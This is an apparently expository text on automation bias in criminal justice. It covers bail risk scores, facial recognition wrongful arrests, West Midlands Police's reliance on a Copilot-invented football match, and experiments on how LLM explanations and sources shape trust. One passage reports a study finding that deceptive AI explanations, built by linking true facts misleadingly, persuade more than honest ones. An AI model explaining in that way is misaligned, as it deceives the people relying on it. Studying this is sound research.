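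Influence over the tool also seemed to matter. Two users of the same dashboard knew its data were stale. One had complained repeatedly without effect and ignored the dashboard, while the other had joined a project to improve the data and kept using it. In another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust it even slightly. But people who are willing to use a tool may still rely on it inappropriately. Several of Snow's interviewees liked their tool because it usually agreed with them, much like the Dutch officers who trusted advice that fitted their own view.

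Fear of blame can lead people to follow a tool or to override it, depending on which mistake others will notice. A social worker who ignores five flags will face hard questions if the child is harmed, but she risks little by making an unnecessary visit. Snow suspected that this caution, rather than automation bias, explained the one case of deference. She found nobody who closed a case against their own judgement because the tool gave it a low score, which would have been a clearer sign of automation bias.

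A judge faces a similar imbalance, because a released defendant who commits a crime may make the news, but nobody can identify the detained defendants who would have behaved well. Showing the score to Dane County judges reduced their disagreement with cash bail recommendations by about 15% of its original level, and their disagreement with signature bond recommendations by about 23%. If fear of blame had driven the judges, disagreement should have fallen more for cash bail.

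### The comparison that field studies leave out

Field studies rarely compare explained scores with unexplained ones. In Dane County, judges received either a printout with the scores and the facts behind them or no printout at all, so the trial could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the score. If the list of convictions helped judges reject bad recommendations while the score made them more likely to follow any recommendation, the two effects could have cancelled out. None of the other field studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss makes this comparison either. They examine what happened after a tool was introduced or when judges departed from its recommendations.

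A third group of cases, in which the judge saw the scores and recommendation without the criminal history, would have separated the two effects, but this design would need a larger sample. The trial needed 1,891 cases to measure a 5.6-point change in agreement with a standard error of 2 points. If explaining the score changed agreement by half as much, researchers would need about 7,600 cases in total across the groups with and without the explanation to detect it equally well.

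Judges' memory of other cases could also skew a comparison of explained and unexplained scores. The same judges in Dane County worked with the printout in some hearings and without it in others, and a judge who has seen a few hundred PSA printouts can guess that a young man with a pending charge will score high. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited this risk by counting only each person's first arrest, and an earlier check found no sign that one case affected the next. But a simple score is unusually easy to learn, and a judge who has memorized the points could work out the reasons for a score shown without an explanation. Researchers could avoid the problem by assigning whole courts, instead of single cases, to explained or unexplained scores, though they would then need many courts.

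## Facial recognition matches treated as proof

Facial recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces, usually with a score for how similar each one is. A police officer cannot check this score the way a judge can check a Public Safety Assessment score, by adding up the points. The similarity score is often the only reason the officer sees for suspecting someone, but it does not measure the chance that the person is guilty. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), a court filing published by the American Civil Liberties Union, US police are known to have wrongly arrested 15 people after relying on incorrect search results.

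### How a search produces a suspect

Detectives usually need a one-to-many search, which compares a picture of an unknown person (the probe image) with every face in a gallery, whereas software at a passport gate compares one face with one photograph. The gallery may hold custody photographs, driving-licence photographs or pictures from the internet. Investigators in England and Wales send the probe image to a trained colleague, who searches the custody photographs in the Police National Database, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*.

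The software converts each face into a template, a list of numbers, and calculates a similarity score between the probe's template and each one in the gallery. The operator then sees a candidate list of the faces with the highest scores or all those above a set threshold. The culprit may be far down the list or missing from it, and if his photograph is not in the gallery, every candidate is innocent.

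Vendors choose the scale of the score, so some use percentages and others use numbers up to 1,000. A vendor that squared all its scores would turn 93% into 86%, but the search would still rank the faces in the same order. So the percentage has no fixed meaning outside the system that produced it. It also gives an officer nothing to verify, because it does not show which features of the two faces are alike or how many other people share them.

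### Why 93% similar is not 93% likely

Suppose police search a gallery of one million people, and the software returns everyone who scores at least 93%. These figures are invented:

- One innocent person in 100,000 looks enough like the probe image to reach that score.
- The culprit is in the gallery half the time.
- When he is there, the search finds him 90% of the time.

An average search then returns

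innocent candidates = 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 10

guilty candidates = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

chance that a given candidate is the culprit = 0.45 ÷ 10.45 ≈ 4%.

The search is still valuable because it raises each candidate's chance of being the culprit to about one in 23, from an average of one in two million for people in the gallery. A detective who threw away every list would lose the culprit in 45 searches out of 100, which is a serious harm from under-reliance. But arresting a candidate at this stage would be a mistake.

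The 4% depends on the assumptions. If only one innocent person in ten million reached the threshold, a candidate would be the culprit 82% of the time. If the rate were one in 100,000, a search of a larger gallery of ten million people that always included the culprit would return, on average, 100 innocent candidates and 0.9 guilty ones, and the chance would fall below 1%. Florida's shared police system, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU.

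The detective's next step matters more than the score. The table continues the example, again with invented figures. Each row shows how often a second piece of evidence would point to a guilty candidate and how often it would point to an innocent one.

| Second piece of evidence | Points to a guilty candidate | Points to an innocent candidate | Chance of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4% |
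| The detective thinks the two faces match | 90% | 50% | 7% |
| A witness picks the candidate's photograph | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| Both of these | 72% | 20% | 14% |
| Phone records place the candidate at the scene | 90% | 1% | 80% |

The first two checks add little because they test resemblance again. The software has already selected people who look like the culprit, so an innocent candidate will often pass. The 14% is generous because it assumes that the detective's and the witness's mistakes are independent. Phone records are much stronger evidence because looking like the culprit does not put an innocent man's phone at the scene.

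### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman with a fake US Army identity card withdrew tens of thousands of dollars from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Facial recognition software linked the security footage to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother who lived more than 1,000 miles away in Tennessee. Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, said police in neighbouring West Fargo had first identified her with their own system, as Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) reported. West Fargo uses Clearview AI, a commercial service. Its police chief said the software had found a "potential suspect with similar features" and that his department passed this on as intelligence, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

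If the information reached Fargo in those words, it described only a resemblance. A Fargo detective then compared the footage with Lipps's driving-licence photograph and social media pictures. He concluded from her facial features, body type and hair that she was the woman in the footage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification*. This was the weak kind of check in the second row of the table. The stills from the footage were also poor. Lipps's defence lawyer, Jay Greenwood, told Fox News' *Facial recognition jails innocent grandmother, attorney says* that they came from badly placed cameras above the suspect, and that detectives did no other investigation before the arrest.

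Nobody from the department contacted Lipps before US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July 2025. Her bank records were much better evidence than a denial would have been, because they showed her buying cigarettes and depositing Social Security cheques in Tennessee when police said she was in Fargo. Greenwood and Lipps met Fargo police on 19 December, and the case was dismissed on Christmas Eve.

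She was in jail from 14 July to 24 December, which is 163 days, or a little over five months. News reports range from four months to six, and Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* uses four, five and six. The four-month figure comes from the 108 days she spent in a Tennessee jail before North Dakota officers collected her.

It is less clear why Lipps was held for the first 108 days. Most accounts describe her as a fugitive awaiting extradition, but Fargo's current police chief told Fox News that Tennessee held her on a probation violation and did not notify North Dakota of her extradition waiver until 20 October. If the violation alone would have kept her in jail for part of that time, the facial recognition match did not cause the full 108 days of detention. The Fargo charges directly caused the 55 days of detention after her transfer.

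Zibolski admitted in March 2026 that his department had made errors. Lipps sued the city and the detective that September (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*). She is seeking $10 million (Carmenaty, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest*). The city declined to comment on the suit.

### A 93% match in Jacksonville Beach

The case of Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, shows how other evidence can seem to confirm a false match. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's with him in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. A facial recognition search using an image from the restaurant's cameras listed Dillon among the possible matches, with a score of 93% according to local news reports. Police arrested him in 2024 and held him overnight.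 Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

The ACLU's filing gives Dillon's side of the case, and no court has yet decided whether its allegations are true. The lead investigator allegedly left several facts out of his application for an arrest warrant:

- The picture used for the search was of low quality.
- A search of licence-plate records indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around that date.
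- The suspect was reportedly a regular customer, which is hard to square with a home 300 miles away.
- Dillon had distinctive physical features that did not match the suspect's.
- He firmly denied the crime.

A magistrate who knew these facts would have had good reason to ask for more evidence, although the facts don't prove that Dillon was innocent. Cameras can miss a car, for example.

The application did include an identification from a photo array, in which a witness looks at a suspect's photograph among those of several other people, but this witness had not seen the crime. The array also had a flaw that arises whenever the suspect comes from a face search. Officers normally fill an array with people who look like the suspect, but the search picks the suspect because he looks like the culprit. An innocent suspect is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than anyone else in the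 array, and a witness with an accurate memory may well choose him. In more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests, a witness picked the software's false match from an array.

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, which ran searches for Jacksonville Beach, later arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, over a stolen car. His case also involved a false match followed by a photo array. He spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped all charges in May 2026.

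Police have sometimes acted on matches with low scores. In 2015, FACES gave low confidence to a match between a suspected Jacksonville drug dealer and Willie Allen Lynch. An analyst nevertheless sent officers Lynch's photograph and criminal record and named him as the likely culprit. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but he could not get enough information about the search before trial to challenge it. If the analyst was mistaken, better scores would not have prevented the error, because he had already disregarded the low score.

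### How common the practice is

In *Arrested by AI* (2025), The Washington Post examined 23 US police departments with detailed records of their facial recognition searches. It found that 15 had arrested people the software identified, despite having no independent evidence linking them to the crime. The newspaper also documented eight wrongful arrests. According to Tom's Hardware, investigators in all eight cases had skipped basic steps, such as checking an alibi or comparing physical descriptions.

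These findings show that several departments arrested people on a match alone, but they do not show how often police relied too heavily on matches. Some of the people arrested without other evidence were probably guilty, and nobody has counted the wrong matches that detectives correctly dropped. Departments that keep detailed records may also differ from the rest. A wrongful arrest becomes public only if someone discovers the mistake, so the 15 known cases are a minimum.

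British police run more than 300,000 facial recognition searches a year on stored images, as opposed to live camera feeds. A 2026 inspection of forces in England and Wales and the National Crime Agency found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a possible match. Some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to, according to the summary published by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. The inspectors found only a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action", according to the report as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

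The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, surveyed 779 users of the Police National Database. A facial recognition match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reported that nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. The survey reached only 13% of eligible users and measured their knowledge, not their behaviour. But officers who think a match is evidence of identification have less reason to look for other evidence.

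The small number of cases found is only mildly reassuring, because forces kept poor records of their searches. Of the 43 forces in England and Wales, only two had audited the correct number of search files. Another 22 sent in incomplete figures or none, and seven had not appointed an auditor.

At least one wrongful arrest in England resembles the American ones. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) describes how police arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton after software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. He said he had never visited the city. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says police held him for nine hours.

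Police can reduce false matches by raising the score threshold, but they also lose some true ones. In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found that the national database's algorithm would return more false matches for some demographic groups at the threshold then in use. Police chiefs announced a higher threshold that November, then lowered it the same month after feedback from officers. Inspectors could not say for certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

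Suppose that, in the earlier example, a higher threshold cuts the innocent candidates from ten to one per search, but the software finds the culprit in only 60% of possible cases instead of 90%. A candidate is then the culprit 23% of the time instead of 4%, but police find 30 culprits per 100 searches instead of 45. If the software produces ten times as many false matches for one group as for another, the same score is much weaker evidence against a member of the first group.

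### Automation bias or careless investigation

These arrests alone cannot establish automation bias, though they look like textbook cases of it and the ACLU describes Dillon's that way. A detective who never checks leads would also have arrested Lipps on an anonymous tip. Showing automation bias would require establishing that the same detective would have checked the tip but did not check the match.

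The two best-documented cases also differ in what seems to have gone wrong. In Fargo, by Greenwood's account, police never looked for the evidence that would have cleared Lipps. In Jacksonville Beach, the investigator allegedly had contrary evidence and left it out. That could be automation bias in its strong form, but the outcome would be the same if it were confirmation bias once he had settled on a suspect, or a deliberate attempt to get a warrant.

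The Washington Post's figures also do not show how often the 15 departments arrested people on an uncorroborated tip from a human informant. If that was just as common, the departments had a problem with evidence in general.

The software still contributed to the harm even if the detectives trusted it no more than they would have trusted a person. Without the search, Fargo police would have had no reason to think of a woman in Tennessee. A witness who names a suspect usually names someone she knows, who often lives nearby and could have been at the scene. A face search returns lookalikes from anywhere in the gallery, so careless checking is more dangerous with this kind of lead. Detroit and Indiana now forbid arrests based only on a match and a photo line-up.

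### When people see the computer's verdict first

Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann isolated the effect of a verdict in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) by showing people the same faces with different labels. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person while a label on the screen gave an answer, which was usually right. In all three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong.

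John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether a computer's verdict on whether two faces match influences people differently from a human's. They asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely pairs of faces were to show the same person. Some saw a verdict they believed came from a computer, some saw one they believed came from a human, and some saw none. The verdicts shifted ratings by about one step on the scale, and by the same amount for both sources, although volunteers had said they distrusted human identifications more.

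This does not meet Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's strict definition of automation bias. It fits the suggestion that some detectives would mishandle any confident lead. The distinction matters little to the person in the photograph, since a wrong verdict increased the chance of a wrong identification in either case.

Howard and colleagues also found that the labels changed how much resemblance people required before calling two faces the same, but did not make them worse at telling faces apart. This helps explain why a detective's own comparison is a poor safeguard. Suppose a detective who did not know that software had selected a face would accept 90% of guilty candidates and 50% of innocent ones, as in the table above, and that knowing about the match raises her acceptance of guilty candidates to 95%. If her ability to tell faces apart stays the same, the standard statistical model of such decisions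 implies that her acceptance of innocent candidates rises to about 64%, or from five to 6.4 innocent candidates in an average search.

People also reject correct matching decisions from facial recognition systems. In *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks* (2023), Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock gave participants the decisions of a simulated system that was more than 90% accurate. Over five experiments, participants did better with the system than without it, but worse than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its errors, even when it erred only on pairs of faces that people usually judged correctly without help.

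Those experiments used pairs of faces, whereas a detective sees a list of people the software chose because they resemble the suspect. David White and colleagues tested this harder task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), using candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students. Specially trained facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points, which would still leave an error rate of roughly 30%. The ACLU gives the same figure for professional examiners. The study did not vary the computer's verdict, so it shows how hard the task is but not how much the software biases people.

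None of these four experiments tested detectives or included an explanation of the computer's result. The obvious way to explain a face match is with a heat map of the features that raised the score. An examiner would have good reason to doubt the match if the map highlighted a shadow or the rim of a pair of glasses. But a map that highlighted the eyes and jaw would prove no more than the shared scar in the earlier example, because an innocent lookalike would produce the same map.

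A fair test would use innocent candidates from real searches, because random strangers would be too easy to reject. Some examiners would see only the two faces, others would also see the computer's result, and the rest would see the faces, the result and a heat map.

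## Fluent reasons from language models in police work

Facial recognition systems usually give officers a score without reasons, but language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, give reasons with almost every answer. A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes its answer, by repeatedly predicting which words should come next, so the reasons can be just as wrong as the answer. At West Midlands Police, a false statement from Copilot passed through several officers and ended up in the force's case for banning a football club's supporters. In experiments, explanations have mostly made people more likely to accept a model's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources have helped people catch its errors.

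### An argument for the answer

The list of points behind a Public Safety Assessment score shows exactly how the tool calculated it. By contrast, a chatbot's reasons support its answer but do not necessarily describe how the model arrived at it, as Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Users cannot tell whether the reasons describe the process, and even developers find this hard to establish.

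People often assume that a language model's stated reasons show how it reached its answer. Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, and many took its step-by-step working or its citations as a roughly faithful account of its process. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this idea.

Suppose an analyst gives a model 40 intelligence reports and asks for a summary of what is known about "the gang" stealing from building sites. The summary attributes the thefts to one group, citing witnesses at three sites who saw a blue van with a damaged rear door. The reports mention a blue van at only two sites, and a damaged door at only one of those. The analyst can find this mistake by reading them. But even if all three reports did mention the van, she would not know why the model wrote "one group". Her mention of a gang may have been the main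 reason. If she asks the model for its reasons, it will write another plausible paragraph, which may not mention her wording.

### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham without its supporters. The city's safety advisory group had told Villa not to give Maccabi supporters tickets, as West Midlands Police had recommended. In a written report to the group, the police stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but that match never took place.

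In a letter to Parliament, Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, traced the error:

- On 5 September, the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The silver commander, who was in charge of tactics, received the result by email that day and noted it in his plan.
- On 17 September, the intelligence manager included it in a briefing to the first meeting of the gold group, which set the strategy.
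- On 23 October, it appeared in the written report for the safety group.

The false match therefore went uncorrected for nearly seven weeks, although anyone could have checked it in a minute against West Ham's published results. A football officer had also searched Google, but Guildford does not say what the search returned.

The force had people whose job was to check such material. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary, found that some of the information in the report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure. The commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The Home Affairs Committee, a committee of MPs, similarly found in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence". It also criticised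 the safety group for not challenging the police evidence.

The force's first explanations of the error were wrong. On 1 December, Guildford told the committee that the match had come from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January, he said the force did not use AI and the source was a Google search. He corrected this in writing on 12 January, and later said he had learned about Copilot on 9 January. By then, an interviewee had told Cooke's inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination", the usual term for something a language model has made up.

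The committee accepted that Guildford had not deliberately misled it. Further evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody had told him about it at first. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the committee criticised him for not investigating properly after MPs asked about AI in December.

### How much the AI errors mattered

The false match cannot have persuaded the safety group to make its initial recommendation for the ban. The group made it on 16 October, a week before the written report, and Cooke found that the police briefing that day did not include the report's additional errors. However, he noted that the commanders would have had those errors in mind. The group had the report when it reconsidered the ban on 24 October.

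Other material from Copilot may have mattered more. The committee saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam came from a Copilot query. Some of the AI material was in a letter the gold commander sent to the safety group on 10 October, before the group recommended the ban. The committee does not specify which claims came from Copilot.

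Cooke concluded that confirmation bias about how Maccabi supporters would behave had influenced the force's assessment, and the committee agreed. One example is the claim that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river. The official Dutch reports recorded instead that someone had thrown a Maccabi supporter into a canal. The force had already reviewed those reports, so it could have corrected the claim, whatever its source.

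Confirmation bias is a less convincing explanation for why the force first accepted the West Ham match. In early September, the force was still planning to admit away supporters, and Cooke describes a genuine desire to accommodate them, so it had no settled case against them for the match to confirm. Accepting the match unchecked looks more like automation bias or ordinary carelessness, though confirmation bias may help explain why nobody questioned it in October. As with the wrongful arrests, there is no way to know whether officers would have checked the same claim from a colleague.

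There is also no evidence that an explanation misled anyone. The letters from Cooke and Guildford do not record whether Copilot's output included a reason or a source for the match. Once the claim was in the commander's plan, later readers may not have known that it came from AI, in which case a general distrust of AI would not have helped them.

Storey's *Police chief referred to watchdog days after retiring over Maccabi ban scandal* reports that Guildford retired in January 2026 and that the force referred a senior officer and a staff member to the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), over its use of AI. In August, the IOPC announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet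 decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

The word "hallucination" may explain where the match came from, but not how it reached the safety group. Sampson, a former UK biometrics commissioner, urges police in *A New Year’s resolution for AI* not to blame the software in such cases. He points out that the public already fears they will.

### Sources, explanations and contradictions

After watching people use ChatGPT, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment to test which features of an answer affect how much people rely on it. They recruited 308 online workers in the United States and gave each eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. An AI called "Theta" answered each question and was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The researchers prepared all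 the answers in advance using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Confidence when the AI was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78% | 33% | 4.9 |
| With explanation | 83% | 22% | 5.5 |
| With sources | 68% | 27% | 5.4 |
| With both | 77% | 20% | 5.6 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Averaged over answers with and without sources, acceptance rose from 70% to 79% for right answers and from 73% to 80% for wrong ones. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the increase for wrong answers is about 5 points either way. Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers from 73% to 77% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 81% to 73%.

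The high rates of over-reliance are partly due to the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose ones that most people in a pilot study had got wrong without help, so many participants would have given the wrong answer anyway. The main experiment had no group without AI, so it is impossible to say how many.

Sources helped even though people seldom opened them. Participants clicked on a link in only 26% of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not. This difference may exist because more careful people were more likely to click. People who opened a source still failed to give the right answer in 63% of the cases where the AI was wrong, although the sources were generally accurate.

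This was also a favourable test, because all the sources were real and relevant. Kim and colleagues cite other research in which AI search engines made statements that their cited sources did not support, and ChatGPT invented sources. An officer who trusts an answer because it has a link, without opening the link, could be worse off than one who sees no link.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the AI answered yes, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers that came with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those that came with consistent ones (p = .002).

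That 70% is close to the 73% for wrong answers with no explanation, so the contradictions may have done little more than cancel out the explanation's persuasive effect. The comparison also rests on three questions that the researchers did not choose at random and that may have been easier. A better model would presumably contradict itself less often, giving readers fewer clues when it is wrong.

Explanations can raise both accuracy and over-reliance, as in the invented example at the start. At the rates in the table, adding an explanation to the sources would raise accuracy if the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Participants also rated answers with an explanation and sources as better justified than answers with sources alone, even when the answer was wrong.

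### Longer, more cautious and deceptive explanations

People may find an explanation convincing partly because it is long. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues (2024) tested how confident people were in a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

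The researchers compared people's confidence in a model's answer with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to that answer. They call the difference the calibration gap. If the model's confidence is 60% and people's is 85%, the gap is 25 points. They also measured a discrimination gap, the difference between how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. In a UC Irvine release (2025), Mark Steyvers described the problem as a disconnect between what models know and what people think models know.

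Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. This is more promising than a general warning, because readers can see which answers to doubt. In the invented intelligence summary, "one group may be responsible, but this is uncertain" would give the analyst more reason to open the reports than a fluent paragraph about the van. But the result concerns trust in the answers, so it does not show that people would reject more of the wrong ones. Cautious wording also cannot expose an error when the model is highly confident in its answer.

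The tone of an explanation is also a poor guide to its honesty. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment on false news headlines and misleading AI advice, in which 1,192 people made 23,840 judgements. Deceptive reasons made the AI's false classifications more persuasive, and they persuaded people more than honest reasons did. One way to deceive, according to the paper, is to connect true facts in a misleading way. Someone who checked each fact separately could then find nothing wrong.

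An officer can accidentally elicit a misleading explanation from police software, even though the software is not normally designed to deceive. Kim and colleagues got their explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. A detective who asks a model why the evidence points to a particular suspect may likewise get a persuasive case against an innocent person. Asking for the evidence on both sides at least avoids building the conclusion into the question.

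### Invented cases in court

Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, describes how Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an entire opinion in July 2025. It contained made-up quotations, misdescribed rulings and a reference to a case that apparently never existed. She argues that such inventions hide the real basis of an answer, while fluent writing discourages lawyers from questioning it. Together, she argues, they undermine the explanations and human oversight that European law requires.

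Her argument is based on law rather than an experiment, so it does not show how often judges or lawyers miss invented cases. The New Jersey opinion does show that trained professionals can miss them. A lawyer can look up a cited case in minutes, just as an officer can look up a football result, but nobody did so in time in either instance. Checking a real case takes longer because the lawyer has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument.

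### Police reports drafted by AI

Language models now also write first drafts of police reports. Draft One, a product from the US company Axon, drafts a report from the audio of an officer's body camera. The officer must then correct and approve the draft.

A draft like this can contain errors that are easy to miss. Suppose a man says "I never pushed her" over traffic noise, and the draft quotes him as saying "I pushed her". The misquotation reads naturally, so the officer has to compare it with the recording to catch the error. She also has to check that the draft attributes each remark to the right person, and add what the microphone could not pick up, such as a bruise or a nod. Failing to notice that such a detail is missing would be an omission error.

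The officer was at the incident, so her own memory is evidence independent of the draft. But the pilots in the cockpit experiments "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared. An officer who reads a fluent draft before recalling the incident for herself might make the same kind of mistake.

Draft One can leave blanks for the officer to fill in, which makes her look at those passages but not at the complete sentences around them. A California law in effect since January 2026 requires police to disclose the use of AI in a report. The officer must sign that she has reviewed the report and that its facts are correct. The police must also keep the first draft, which would let a defence lawyer see what the officer changed. But if she changed nothing, the lawyer cannot tell whether the draft was accurate or she failed to read it properly.

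In a randomised trial with police in Manchester, New Hampshire, Ian Adams and colleagues found that AI drafts did not help officers write reports faster. That result does not show how many mistakes officers would catch in a draft, which is harder to measure than writing time.

To find out, researchers could have officers attend staged incidents and then give them draft reports with planted errors, such as a wrong quotation, a missing injury and a remark attributed to the wrong person. They would count the errors left in the signed reports and the correct statements that officers changed for the worse. Another group would write reports without a draft. Some drafts could link each sentence to the matching moment in the recording, to test whether officers use the links more often than Kim and colleagues' participants used theirs.

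## Warnings, second checks and deciding before seeing the advice

Courts, legislators and police forces use explanations to protect people from a tool's errors, along with written warnings, checks by a second person, and rules about what evidence an officer needs before acting. In experiments on bail and reoffending, warnings did not improve decisions, and groups followed an AI more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. Combining a tool's output with the judgements of people who had not seen it raised accuracy but also let more of the tool's errors through.

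### A secret score with five warnings

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included high COMPAS scores for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. His two sentences totaled six years in confinement and five under supervision.

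Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept the tool's weights secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could see his scores and check the 21 questions and answers attached to them, such as whether he had 12 previous arrests. Those questions and answers are half of a feature-based explanation, because they show the inputs without their weights. Loomis could have caught a miscounted arrest, but not whether COMPAS gave arrests too much weight.

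The court ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision, and the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any sentencing report with COMPAS scores must state these limits and warn the judge that:

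- the company has kept secret how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
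- its purpose was to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

These warnings give a judge reasons for caution but no way to tell which scores are wrong. The warning about minority offenders comes closest, since it specifies a group and a direction of error, but it doesn't include how much to adjust the score. The justices wrote that they could not judge the reliability of the research on COMPAS. A trial judge who reads the warnings has even less information for deciding how much weight to give the score.

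Loomis's own case shows that a warning may have little effect. His sentencing report already stated that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still told the judge that the scores were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence", and the judge cited them when he ruled out probation.

The trial judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on this statement when it let the sentence stand, although the judge had not known of the new cautions. He may have been right, but the pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire message had been wrong about what they would do. Testing such a claim takes a randomised trial like the one in Dane County, because it can't be done in a single case.

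### Testing the warnings

In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested whether the Wisconsin warnings change bail decisions. The participants were 878 lay people in the United States with jury experience, and the fifty cases were real, with known outcomes. The table gives the results as summarised by Max Planck Law, a network of German research institutes.

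| Version | Effect on bail decisions |
|---|---|
| The court's warnings | None detected |
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
| Plain warnings, plus a statement that the predictions have low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| The court's warnings, without a first decision before the prediction | None detected |
| More cases of violent crime | Essentially the same |
| Feedback and rewards for right answers | Small, weakly significant |
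| Feedback, rewards and strong graphical warnings | People followed the advice less |

The warnings changed participants' estimates of how likely a defendant was to reoffend, and their confidence in those estimates, but not their decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years. A researcher who had measured only the estimates and confidence might have concluded that the warnings worked.

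Only the most forceful version clearly changed decisions, and it made them worse through under-reliance, because people rejected the advice more when it was closer to the truth. Even indiscriminate distrust would do harm with a tool like COMPAS, which *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi) describes as slightly over 65% accurate. If a warning made people reverse ten more predictions at random, they would correct about 3.5 errors and introduce about 6.5.

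Participants in the experiment may have had little over-reliance to reduce. In the earlier bail experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people rarely changed their predictions after seeing the advice. A warning might have more effect on people who usually defer to a tool, though it might have less on a judge who reads the same five cautions in every file.

### What the EU AI Act asks of people

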